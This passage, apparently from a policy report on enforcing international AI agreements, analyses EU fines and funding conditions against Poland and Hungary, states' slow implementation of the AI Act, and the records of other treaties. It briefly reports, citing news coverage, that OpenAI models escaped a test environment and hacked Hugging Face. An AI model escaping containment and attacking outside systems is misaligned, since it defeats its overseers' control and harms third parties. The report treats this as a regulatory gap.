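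After the Court threatened Poland with a daily fine over logging in the Białowieża Forest, Poland withdrew its heavy machinery, and in January 2018 the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, dropped the environment minister who had defended the logging. The Court never had to impose the fine. The same party stayed in power, so the retreat was not the result of an election. But the government had little at stake in one forest. It also did not fully carry out the final judgment, and the Commission opened a new procedure over this failure in February 2021.

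The Turów mine mattered much more to Poland, because it feeds a power station that supplies several per cent of the country's electricity. The Czech Republic sued Poland under Article 259 in February 2021, complaining that the mine was draining groundwater from its border villages. In May the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop mining until the judgment. Poland refused, and in September the vice-president imposed a fine of €500,000 a day. In February 2022 Poland agreed to pay the Czech side €45 million and to limit the damage, and the Czech government withdrew its case. The fine never stopped the mining, but it may have encouraged the settlement, because its total passed €45 million after 90 days.

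Poland's dispute over its judges concerned a central part of the government's programme. A new Disciplinary Chamber at the Supreme Court could suspend judges and cut their pay, and its critics saw it as a way to punish judges who ruled against the government. In July 2021 the Court of Justice's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared such orders not binding on the country. In October the vice-president imposed a fine of €1 million a day. The Polish parliament abolished the chamber in June 2022 but replaced it with a new disciplinary body and left other disputed rules in place. The Court halved the fine in April 2023, and it ended with the final judgment that June.

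Hungary has resisted longest. In December 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary had unlawfully prevented people from applying for asylum and had sent others back across the border without proper procedures. Hungary kept a system that made most applicants begin their claims at its embassies in Belgrade or Kyiv. In June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day until it complied. The Commission had asked for only about €16,000 a day. The judges considered the breach exceptionally serious because Hungary was deliberately avoiding a whole common policy and leaving other states to receive the people it turned away. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán called the decision outrageous and left the asylum rules in place.

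| Case | Daily fine | Period | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Białowieża | At least €100,000 (threatened) | Never began | None |
| Turów | €500,000 | September 2021 to February 2022 | €68.5 million |
| Disciplinary Chamber | €1 million, then €500,000 | November 2021 to June 2023 | €557 million |
| Hungarian asylum rules | €1 million, plus a €200 million lump sum | Since June 2024 | €1.1 billion by December 2026 |

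Hungary's daily fine adds up to €365 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the country's economic output. The fine is 15 times the maximum under the Commission's formula, but a government that believes its border policy wins elections could still consider it worth paying.

### Taking fines out of EU payments

Poland and Hungary refused to comply or to pay their fines. If a government ignores a demand for payment and the reminders that follow, however, the Commission can subtract the fine, with interest, from the EU funds the state is due to receive. It first did this to Poland in February 2022, over Turów, and started the same process against Hungary in September 2024.

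Poland challenged the deductions in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It argued that its settlement with the Czech Republic had cancelled the Turów fine from the start. In May 2024 the court ruled that the settlement had only stopped the fine from growing, and that Poland still owed the amount that had built up while it ignored the order. Otherwise a state could defy an interim order and later erase the penalty by making a deal.

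In February 2025 the General Court also upheld deductions of about €320 million over the Disciplinary Chamber. Poland had argued that it stopped owing the money when it abolished the chamber in July 2022. The judges held that the Commission had to collect the fine for as long as the Court's order stood, and that the April 2023 cut to the fine did not apply to earlier months.

Deducting fines from a state's EU funds gets the fines paid, but it does not bring the state into compliance. Hungary kept its asylum rules for more than two years while its debt grew. Deduction works only because Poland and Hungary receive far more from the EU budget than they owe in fines. A group of states that limited AI training could use the same method only if it held money or goods that its members were waiting for.

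### Conditionality

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows a harsher penalty, in which governments suspend a state's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's basic values. But all the other governments must first agree that such a breach exists, and for years Poland and Hungary protected each other.

Regulation 2020/2092, which the EU adopted in December 2020, links EU funding to the rule of law. If a state breaches the rule of law in a way that directly harms the EU's finances, or seriously risks doing so, the Commission can propose suspending its funds. The Council then decides by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so two governments friendly to that state cannot block the decision. Poland and Hungary sued to annul the regulation, and the Court of Justice dismissed both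 cases in February 2022.

The Commission waited for that ruling, as EU leaders had asked it to, and opened a procedure against Hungary in April 2022. Its main concerns were corruption and rigged public contracts. It proposed to suspend €7.5 billion. In December the Council reduced this to €6.3 billion. It also barred new EU grants to the trusts that run most Hungarian universities, which cut those universities off from the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research fund.

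The €6.3 billion suspended was much more than any fine, equal to more than 17 years of the €1 million daily fine. The suspension also cost Hungary more over time, because EU commitments expire if a state does not use them within a few years. Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and about as much again a year later.

The EU withheld more money under other rules. It froze most of Hungary's regional funding until the government met conditions on fundamental rights, including the independence of its courts. It also tied about €10 billion from its pandemic recovery fund to a list of reforms.

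### The release of December 2023

Orbán's government responded to some of this pressure. It created an anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority, in 2022, and passed a judicial reform in May 2023. On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that the reform met the condition on judicial independence, which gave Hungary access to up to €10.2 billion.

EU leaders were meeting the next day to decide on membership talks with Ukraine and €50 billion in aid. Orbán had threatened to veto both, so the Commission needed his vote while it was judging his reforms. He left the room while the other 26 leaders approved the talks, and he blocked the aid until February. The Commission maintained that its own rules obliged it to decide by a deadline and that Hungary had passed the required law. Many members of the European Parliament thought the Commission had paid Orbán for his cooperation.

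Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024, arguing that the Commission had released the money before the reforms were working and had not properly explained its decision. In February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court to annul the decision, though her advice does not bind the judges. The suit shows one advantage of conditionality over the infringement procedure. The Commission has almost complete freedom to drop an infringement case, but it may release withheld money only if the state has met the conditions, and another institution can ask a court to check whether it did.

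### One case for many breaches

An infringement case usually concerns one law. A government that wants to control its courts can repeal that law and pursue the same aim with others, as Poland did when it replaced the Disciplinary Chamber. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele has argued since 2013 that the Commission should combine related breaches into a single "systemic" infringement case. The Commission would ask the Court to find that the breaches together violate the EU's basic values or the duty of member states to cooperate loyally. To comply, the government would have to repair the whole system. If it refused, the EU would withhold funds from it.

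The proposal needs no treaty change, and it would make it less useful for a state to replace one bad law with another. But the Commission would have to prove a pattern, which is harder than proving that one article of one law breaks a rule. A judgment that told a state to restore judicial independence would also leave more room for argument about when the state had complied. According to a study of the *systemic criterion in the use of infringement proceedings*, the Commission already promises to give high priority to breaches that reveal systemic weaknesses. But that is a rule for choosing cases, and the Commission can still litigate them one law at a time.

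### Two elections

Polish voters removed the governing party in October 2023, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds, based more on the new government's commitments than on changes in the law. The government had presented a plan to restore judicial independence and promised to stop disciplining judges for applying EU law, but most of the disputed laws stayed in force because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, blocked the main bills.

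Hungary changed its laws before it recovered its EU funds. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026 and took office in May. According to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), the new government amended more than 100 laws within months, gave the Integrity Authority more power and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. On 13 October the Council lifted its 2022 suspension of the funds. Hungary recovered €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion because the rest had expired.

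Hungary met the end-of-August deadline for the recovery money, according to Euronews' *Hungary meets deadline to unlock full €10bn EU Recovery Funds* (2026). Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that in November the Commission found Hungary had fulfilled all but one of the conditions, and that sources expected the penalty for the missing one to be "minimal".

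It is too early to know whether officials will apply the new laws. Daniel Freund, a German Green member of the European Parliament, visited Budapest before the Council's decision. He reports in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026) that the reforms largely met the Commission's conditions, but that their effect in practice remained to be seen.

The asylum fine was still accruing. Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026) reported on 2 December that a Tisza member of parliament expected a deal soon. Magyar wants to keep strict border controls, while the Commission insists on full compliance with the Court's rulings.

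### The sum, the deduction or the change of government?

Hungary in 2026 offers an unusual comparison because the same government faced both fines and withheld funds. Within months it met nearly all the conditions on corruption and the courts for releasing the funds, but seven months after taking office it had not ended the asylum breach that led to the fines.

The amounts may explain this. More than €14 billion depended on the first set of reforms, and Hungary would have lost part of it after August, while the fine was €1 million a day with no deadline. But Magyar had also campaigned against corruption and promised to bring the EU money home, so he wanted most of those reforms anyway. Strict border controls are popular in Hungary, and Magyar, like Orbán, supports them. The enforcement school would explain the outcome by the money and Hofmann by the voters, and the Hungarian case fits both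 explanations.

The change of government clearly mattered. Orbán lost billions and made only partial reforms, and Magyar passed the rest in a few months. But the withheld money may have helped bring about that change. Hungary's economy was weak, and the opposition could blame Orbán for the missing billions. Tusk likewise promised Polish voters that he would unblock the recovery funds. If the missing money swayed voters, the EU's pressure worked through an election, which it could not do in a country without free elections. Hungarians also had other reasons to vote against Orbán, though, including corruption and poor public services, and he had won easily in April 2022, when the EU was already holding up the recovery money.

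The dispute over Poland's Disciplinary Chamber is the best evidence that financial pressure can change what a government does while it stays in power, though the fine was not the only pressure. On 1 June 2022 the Commission approved Poland's recovery plan, worth about €35 billion, on condition that Poland abolish the chamber. Parliament passed a law to do so eight days later. Over a year, the daily fine came to about one per cent of the plan's value, so the recovery money probably had more influence. The government conceded only as much as it thought necessary, and the Commission did not release the funds until Tusk was in office.

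Deducting unpaid fines from EU payments seems to have mattered least. Poland settled the Turów dispute days before the Commission made its first deduction, although officials knew that it was coming. Deduction ensured that Poland paid the fines, but they were small next to the funds that the EU was withholding.

### What would settle it

The EU's 2025 change to its formula for fines could serve as a natural experiment. Removing population from the calculation lowered expected fines for poorer, populous states and raised them for richer ones, regardless of how well they complied. Researchers could compare how quickly each group settled cases after a first judgment, before and after the change. If states whose expected fines rose did not settle any faster, the size of the fine would matter little, at least within the range the Commission normally proposes. The comparison would not test the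 effect of a fine as large as Hungary's.

To find out whether withheld money changed votes, researchers could compare Hungarian towns that relied heavily on the suspended programmes with similar towns that did not. If both groups voted alike before 2022 but the first swung further towards Tisza in 2026, the suspension probably lost Orbán votes. Orbán's government could have protected loyal towns with national money, so researchers would also need records of state grants.

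Cabinet papers would be the most useful evidence on Poland. Ministers must have discussed the cost of the fine, the deductions from EU funds and the recovery plan before they abolished the Disciplinary Chamber, and the minutes would show which of these worried them and when. The current government has access to many of those papers and little reason to protect its predecessors, but it has a political interest in what it publishes, so independent historians should choose the documents.

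## Have EU states carried out their own AI law?

Poland and Hungary held out against rules they openly rejected. All 27 governments, by contrast, endorsed the final text of the AI Act in early 2024. How they have carried out the Act is the most direct evidence of what states do under binding AI rules.

The Act is a regulation, so it applies without being written into national law, but national officials have to enforce most of it. By 2 August 2025 each state had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale and can fine the companies responsible, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Each state also had to choose a single point of contact for the Commission and other states, set penalties, and report the authorities' funding and staffing.

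### About ten states out of 27

Three months before the deadline, Kroet (2025) found that at least half the states had not made clear which authorities they would name. In June 2025 the European Commission sent all 27 states a "courtesy reminder", *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which offered help and asked states that expected to be late what political or administrative problems might delay them. A week before the deadline, 21 states had still not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced any authorities, according to Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025).

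The Commission's public list of contact points had seven entries in September 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and eight in March 2026 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service). The list understates what states have done, because some authorities do not yet appear on the Commission's websites (ADAPT Centre, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, keeps a fuller count based on national laws and announcements. The table shows the situation on 17 June 2026.

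| Authorities named | States |
|---|---|
| Both (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One, or only proposed (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| None (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany has probably become the tenth. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July and put the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Denmark's place in the top row is less certain. It named authorities in 2025, but in August 2026 the responsible ministry was still deciding who would oversee the new rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

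### Why so many were late

A state that names an authority must also give it legal power to demand documents and impose fines, and in many states only parliament can do that. The Danish government's bill lapsed because of the March 2026 election. Germany had a draft before its election in early 2025, but the new cabinet adopted a bill only in February 2026. Hungary and Ireland, which both appear in the top row, used government orders instead.

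States also had to decide which of their regulators would do the work. Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies, and the Netherlands proposes to use ten. In Bertuzzi (2026), *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, officials acknowledge there is no quick way to coordinate so many regulators, some of which are short of capacity.

These explanations are plausible, and no government has denied that the duty binds it. But a lack of means cannot be the main cause, because Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta finished before France, the Netherlands and Sweden. Past compliance does not explain the delays either. Italy, which has the worst general record in the EU, was the first to pass a national law implementing the Act, while Sweden, which usually transposes directives on time, had only a proposal. Most of the late states seem to have thought the task could wait.

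Another duty in the same Act supports this reading. All 27 states have published the required list of bodies that protect fundamental rights. They could list existing bodies, so this duty required much less of them.

### No infringement case so far

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* warns that the Commission "may launch" an infringement procedure against a state that missed the deadline. Sixteen months after the deadline, there is no sign that it has opened one. It has acted much faster to enforce some similar duties.

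The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gave states until 17 February 2024 to name a coordinator. The Commission sent letters of formal notice to six states that April and to six more in July. In May 2025 it decided to take five of them to the Court of Justice. Agence Europe reported that the Commission also wrote to 18 states under the Data Governance Act, which covers the sharing of data. Enforcement has been slowest under the Deforestation Regulation, which keeps goods linked to forest clearance off the EU market. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) lists letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland, nearly three years after the deadline. Bulgaria had named authorities for every product except rubber.

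| Law | Deadline for naming authorities | First letters of formal notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | February 2024 | April 2024 | 2 months |
| Data Governance Act | September 2023 | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Deforestation Regulation | December 2023 | November 2026 | 35 months |
| AI Act | August 2025 | None known by December 2026 | At least 16 months |

In June 2026, 18 states lacked at least one AI authority. Fourteen of them were among the 18 that had received letters over the Data Governance Act. If states were late at random, the expected overlap would be 12, and one of 14 or more would occur about one time in ten. This is only weak evidence that the same states are consistently late. Election dates and full parliamentary agendas probably matter as much as national character.

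The Commission may be slower to act when a law's main rules do not yet apply. The EU twice postponed the Deforestation Regulation's duties on companies by a year, which made the missing authorities less urgent. It has also postponed much of the AI Act, but the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its transparency rules since August 2026. In the meantime, Johan Busse, chairman of the Danish Data Ethics Council, says that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

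Kelemen and Pavone's account of forbearance suggests another reason. From November 2025 the Commission was asking these same governments to approve changes to the AI Act, and 18 lawsuits would not have helped win their approval. Nobody has shown that this was the motive. The changes have now passed, so the next year should provide some evidence. If the negotiations held the Commission back, letters should follow soon, but they may not come until late 2027 if it is waiting for the postponed rules to apply.

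### The digital omnibus

The changes began as the digital omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament and the governments in the Council adopted an amended version in 2026, before most of the affected rules took effect. The table combines the dates in the original Act with those in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* and a guide by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

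| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual content without consent or depicts child abuse | None | December 2026 |
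| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

There is a good case that this was legitimate revision. The lawmakers acted openly, followed the normal procedure, and gave every state and company the same extra time. They also added a ban, which governments that only wanted to weaken the Act had no need to do. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and the bodies that assess high-risk systems were ready. Without standards, a company could spend heavily and still not know whether it had complied. Chayes and Chayes would see a new deadline as a sensible response to a rule that nobody could yet follow.

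That case is weaker because governments had helped to create the problem. Only a notifying authority can approve the assessment bodies, and most states had not named one. The adopted EU text attributes the amendments to "certain implementation challenges", without distinguishing delays in the standards from delays by governments. The states that had not named both authorities by June have about 80 per cent of the EU's population. They could have outvoted the others in the Council, although Parliament also had to agree.

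In EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), 31 organisations complained in September 2025 that states were missing deadlines "as the Commission cheers them on". Their letter, published by epicenter.works, pointed to a conflict of interest, because the same states were about to give their opinions on a proposal to "stop the clock".

On balance, the delay looks like a lawful and partly justified revision that also spared governments the embarrassment of having rules they could not enforce. Their failure to name authorities by August 2025 still stands, but the delay will make their record look better than it otherwise would have, because a state without an inspector in August 2026 had fewer rules to enforce. Downs and colleagues made the same point about shallow treaties. Parties to an AI agreement could also improve their record by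 raising a cap on training shortly before one of them was due to exceed it.

### What the Commission does to companies

Only the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so national governments have no part in enforcing them. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

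Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice", so companies get something like EU Pilot before they face a formal case.

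The office is small for this job. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

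By 1 September the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Such questions can lead to a formal investigation, but the Commission had announced none by then.

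The most serious incident also exposed a gap in the Act. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a *New York Times* report, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear how far the Commission can act. An agreement aimed at dangerous training runs would need to cover testing before release.

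### A few firms or 27 governments?

The Commission questioned companies within a month of gaining its powers, but it has apparently not opened a case against any of the states that are more than a year late. The rules on general-purpose models are easier to enforce centrally. They apply to few developers, so one office can deal with all of them, and unlike states, the developers have no vote on the Commission's next proposal. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3 per cent of it, or €600 million, which is far more for its size than the asylum fine costs Hungary each year.

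The omnibus continued in this direction by giving the AI Office responsibility for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms. Some experts want to go further and create a European digital agency to close the enforcement gap, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026).

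But questions are easy to send, and the Commission has yet to show that it will fine or exclude a leading American laboratory. According to Uuk's summary of the *New York Times* report, Commission leaders had not decided whether to regulate more strongly, because doing so could cause economic and geopolitical damage. The Commission may therefore also be lenient towards companies, especially those backed by a powerful government. An open letter in November, also described by Uuk, objected that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

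The Commission's power over foreign companies also depends on the EU market. OpenAI answers its questions partly because it wants to sell to Europeans. An international AI inspectorate would not control access to a market, so it could oversee companies only if their home governments let it. The US and China would probably insist on supervising their own labs. Each company would then answer to the government with the most to gain from its success, and enforcement would again depend on states.

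Four months of central enforcement is too short to show which method works better. The delays in naming authorities are also a limited guide to how states would treat a cap on training, because they involved paperwork that governments neglected, while a cap would forbid something that some governments badly want. A government can also name an authority without giving it the staff to inspect anything.

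The transparency rules allow a fairer comparison, because the AI Office and national authorities enforce the same duties on different companies. Researchers could test a random sample of chatbots and image generators every few months and record which disclose that they are AI or mark their output. They could compare products under the AI Office with those under national authorities, and states that have a working authority with states that do not. The AI Office mostly deals with larger companies, which have more lawyers and more to lose from bad publicity, so researchers would need to compare companies of similar size.

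## What treaties without the EU's courts and money have achieved

The EU has struggled to get its governments to carry out the AI Act, even though it can take them to court. A worldwide agreement would start with weaker tools, because the EU has five advantages that most treaties lack:

- The Court of Justice can hear a case against any member state, whether or not that state agrees.
- National judges apply EU law, so a government that ignores a ruling from Luxembourg may still lose in its own courts.
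- The EU pays its members money that it can withhold.
- A member that leaves loses its place in a market of about 450 million people.
- The same governments deal with each other constantly on many subjects, so one that breaks a rule on asylum soon needs the others' votes on farm subsidies or trade.

Only the United Kingdom has ever left the EU. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the British government's economic forecasts, expects leaving to lower the country's productivity by 4 per cent in the long run. The constant dealings among EU governments and institutions can also weaken enforcement, as when the Commission released Hungarian funds the day before EU leaders needed Orbán's vote on Ukraine. If governments obey EU law only because of the advantages of membership, the EU's experience has little bearing on an AI agreement. The record of other treaties is the best check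 on whether they do.

### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, combines the results of 82 studies that measured what treaties had achieved. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 such studies, but only these 82 gave enough detail to be combined.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child even had worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that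 little will happen if they break them.

The team also compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement as features of treaty design. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier describes enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, perhaps because a country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty sets no penalties.

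These results favour the enforcement school over the management school. They also suggest caution when applying EU evidence to AI, because much of EU law concerns trade, where treaties work even without the EU's courts and money, whereas a cap on AI training would be closer to a security treaty.

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out the comparison of enforcement mechanisms in advance, so the team did not simply pick out a striking pattern afterwards. But that plan also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, which Poirier's later description leaves out. The synthesis converts every result into a Z-statistic, which measures how strong the evidence is that an effect differs from zero. A tiny effect in a huge dataset can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one. If almost every country has joined a treaty, researchers have few non-members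 to compare its members with, so they may miss a real effect.

### Do treaties change states or attract the willing?

States choose which treaties to join, so those that sign may be the ones that would have complied anyway. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people do not, comparing the two groups does not show whether the drug works.

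Von Stein's example is Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In her data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, and those that had not did so in 76 per cent.

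But most of the change came before countries signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years earlier. After she allowed for other measurable differences, countries about to sign behaved like those that had already signed. She then used a statistical model to allow for influences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

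Von Stein was criticising an article by Beth Simmons, which had found that signatories were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their promise. They argued that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions and that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

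Part of the dispute is about when a treaty starts to work. The IMF usually pressed countries to lift their restrictions before they signed, so some may have lifted them in order to sign. The eastern European countries likewise adopted EU law before they joined the EU. Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties seem to have more effect at signing than when they come into legal force. They think the negotiations themselves influence governments, but selection might also explain this finding, because governments may sign when they have just changed their policy.

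The EU's record is unusually good evidence of how governments treat rules they dislike, because a state accepts the whole body of EU law when it joins and can be outvoted afterwards. Germany, for example, had to carry out the directive on environmental information although it alone had voted against it. A worldwide AI agreement would bind only the states that chose to sign, so it might have a better compliance record than EU law and still fail to bind the states most likely to cause harm.

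### The Montreal Protocol and Russia's factories

The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined it. Its Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties, examines suspected breaches. A state can report itself to the committee, or another party or the treaty's secretariat can report it. The committee recommends a response, and a meeting of all the parties decides whether to offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

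The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to comply, and its Multilateral Fund has paid them more than $4 billion towards the cost of switching to other chemicals. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Countries outside the treaty could get an exemption by showing that they followed its rules, so the trade bans penalised breaking the rules more than failing to join. South Korea first expanded its own CFC production, then joined in 1992 after it saw what the trade limits would cost its exporters.

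In 1995 Russia warned the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not end CFC production by the deadline of 1 January 1996. They offered to support funding for the phase-out, but required regular data and, over Russia's objections, allowed it to export CFCs only to a few former Soviet states. Russia was not eligible for the Multilateral Fund, so the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, and a group of donor governments paid instead. Russia closed its last CFC factories in December 2000, almost five years late.

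Management theorists can cite the money and the self-reporting as support, and enforcement theorists can cite the limits on exports. But the case doesn't show what happens when a state openly refuses to comply, because Russia's economy had collapsed and its government never rejected the rule. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so complying with the treaty cost less than its ambition suggests.

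### The Kyoto Protocol and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol had a stronger procedure on paper. Its Compliance Committee had one branch to advise states and another to enforce the rules. Between 2008 and 2011 the enforcement branch suspended Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania from emissions trading because of faults in their records or accounts. All six corrected the faults and regained their rights. Penalties therefore worked to correct bookkeeping faults, which were easy to fix.

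Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to an average of 6 per cent below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. In 2009 they were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would leave the treaty, and said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on emission credits. The treaty required one year's notice, so Canada's exit took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the period ended and before anyone could penalise it for missing the target.

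Canadian courts did not stop this. In 2007, opposition parties had passed a law requiring the government to plan for meeting the target. The campaign group Friends of the Earth sued, but the Federal Court ruled in 2008 that the law left the matter to parliament. After winning a majority, the government had the law repealed in June 2012.

All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their emissions targets, although nine could do so only by using credits from abroad. Many former communist countries had targets far above what they emitted after their industries shrank, so they could comply with little effort. The United States never ratified the treaty.

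The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped penalties and instead has governments set their own targets and review each other's progress. *Beyond Pledge and Review*, a comparison of treaties with such reviews, concludes that review alone gives states few reasons to change their policies significantly. Even without penalties, the United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes.

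### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

The WTO has come closest to having a court like the EU's. Every member accepts the jurisdiction of its dispute system on joining. A panel hears the complaint, and the losing country can appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods to offset up to the value of the trade it is losing. The loser does not have to compensate the winner for trade lost before the ruling.

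Whether a state retaliates also depends on its size. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators let it withhold $21 million a year in trade benefits, including protection for American copyrights. The United States kept the restrictions, and Antigua never retaliated because it had more to lose from a quarrel than the United States did.

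WTO members made retaliation almost impossible to veto, but appointing judges to the Appellate Body still requires every member's consent. The United States, which complained that the body was exceeding its powers, began blocking appointments. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case, and the last judge left a year later.

President Bush lifted his steel tariffs in 2003 after the United States lost its appeal at the WTO and faced EU retaliation. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the steel tariffs that Trump had introduced in 2018. The Biden administration appealed to the WTO's appeal body, which no longer had any judges, so the rulings could not take effect. Trump raised the tariffs to 50 per cent in 2025. The EU had retaliated against the 2018 tariffs within months, without waiting for a ruling. Members can therefore still retaliate without the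 judges, but they have lost an accepted way to decide who is in the wrong.

The EU, China, Japan and others have since agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. The United States has not joined them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea and Iran

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the model that AI proposals cite most often. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the others promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the agency's board of 35 countries finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, where each of those five states has a veto.

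North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. They asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the decision one day before its three months' notice ran out, and in 1994 it froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power stations. That deal collapsed in 2002, and in January 2003 North Korea left, arguing that it had only one day of notice left. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council a month later, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

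Iran has not left, although inspectors can now see little of its programme. The IAEA board found it in breach on 12 June 2025 because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran stopped cooperating with the agency. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Before the 2025 attacks Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of it survives.

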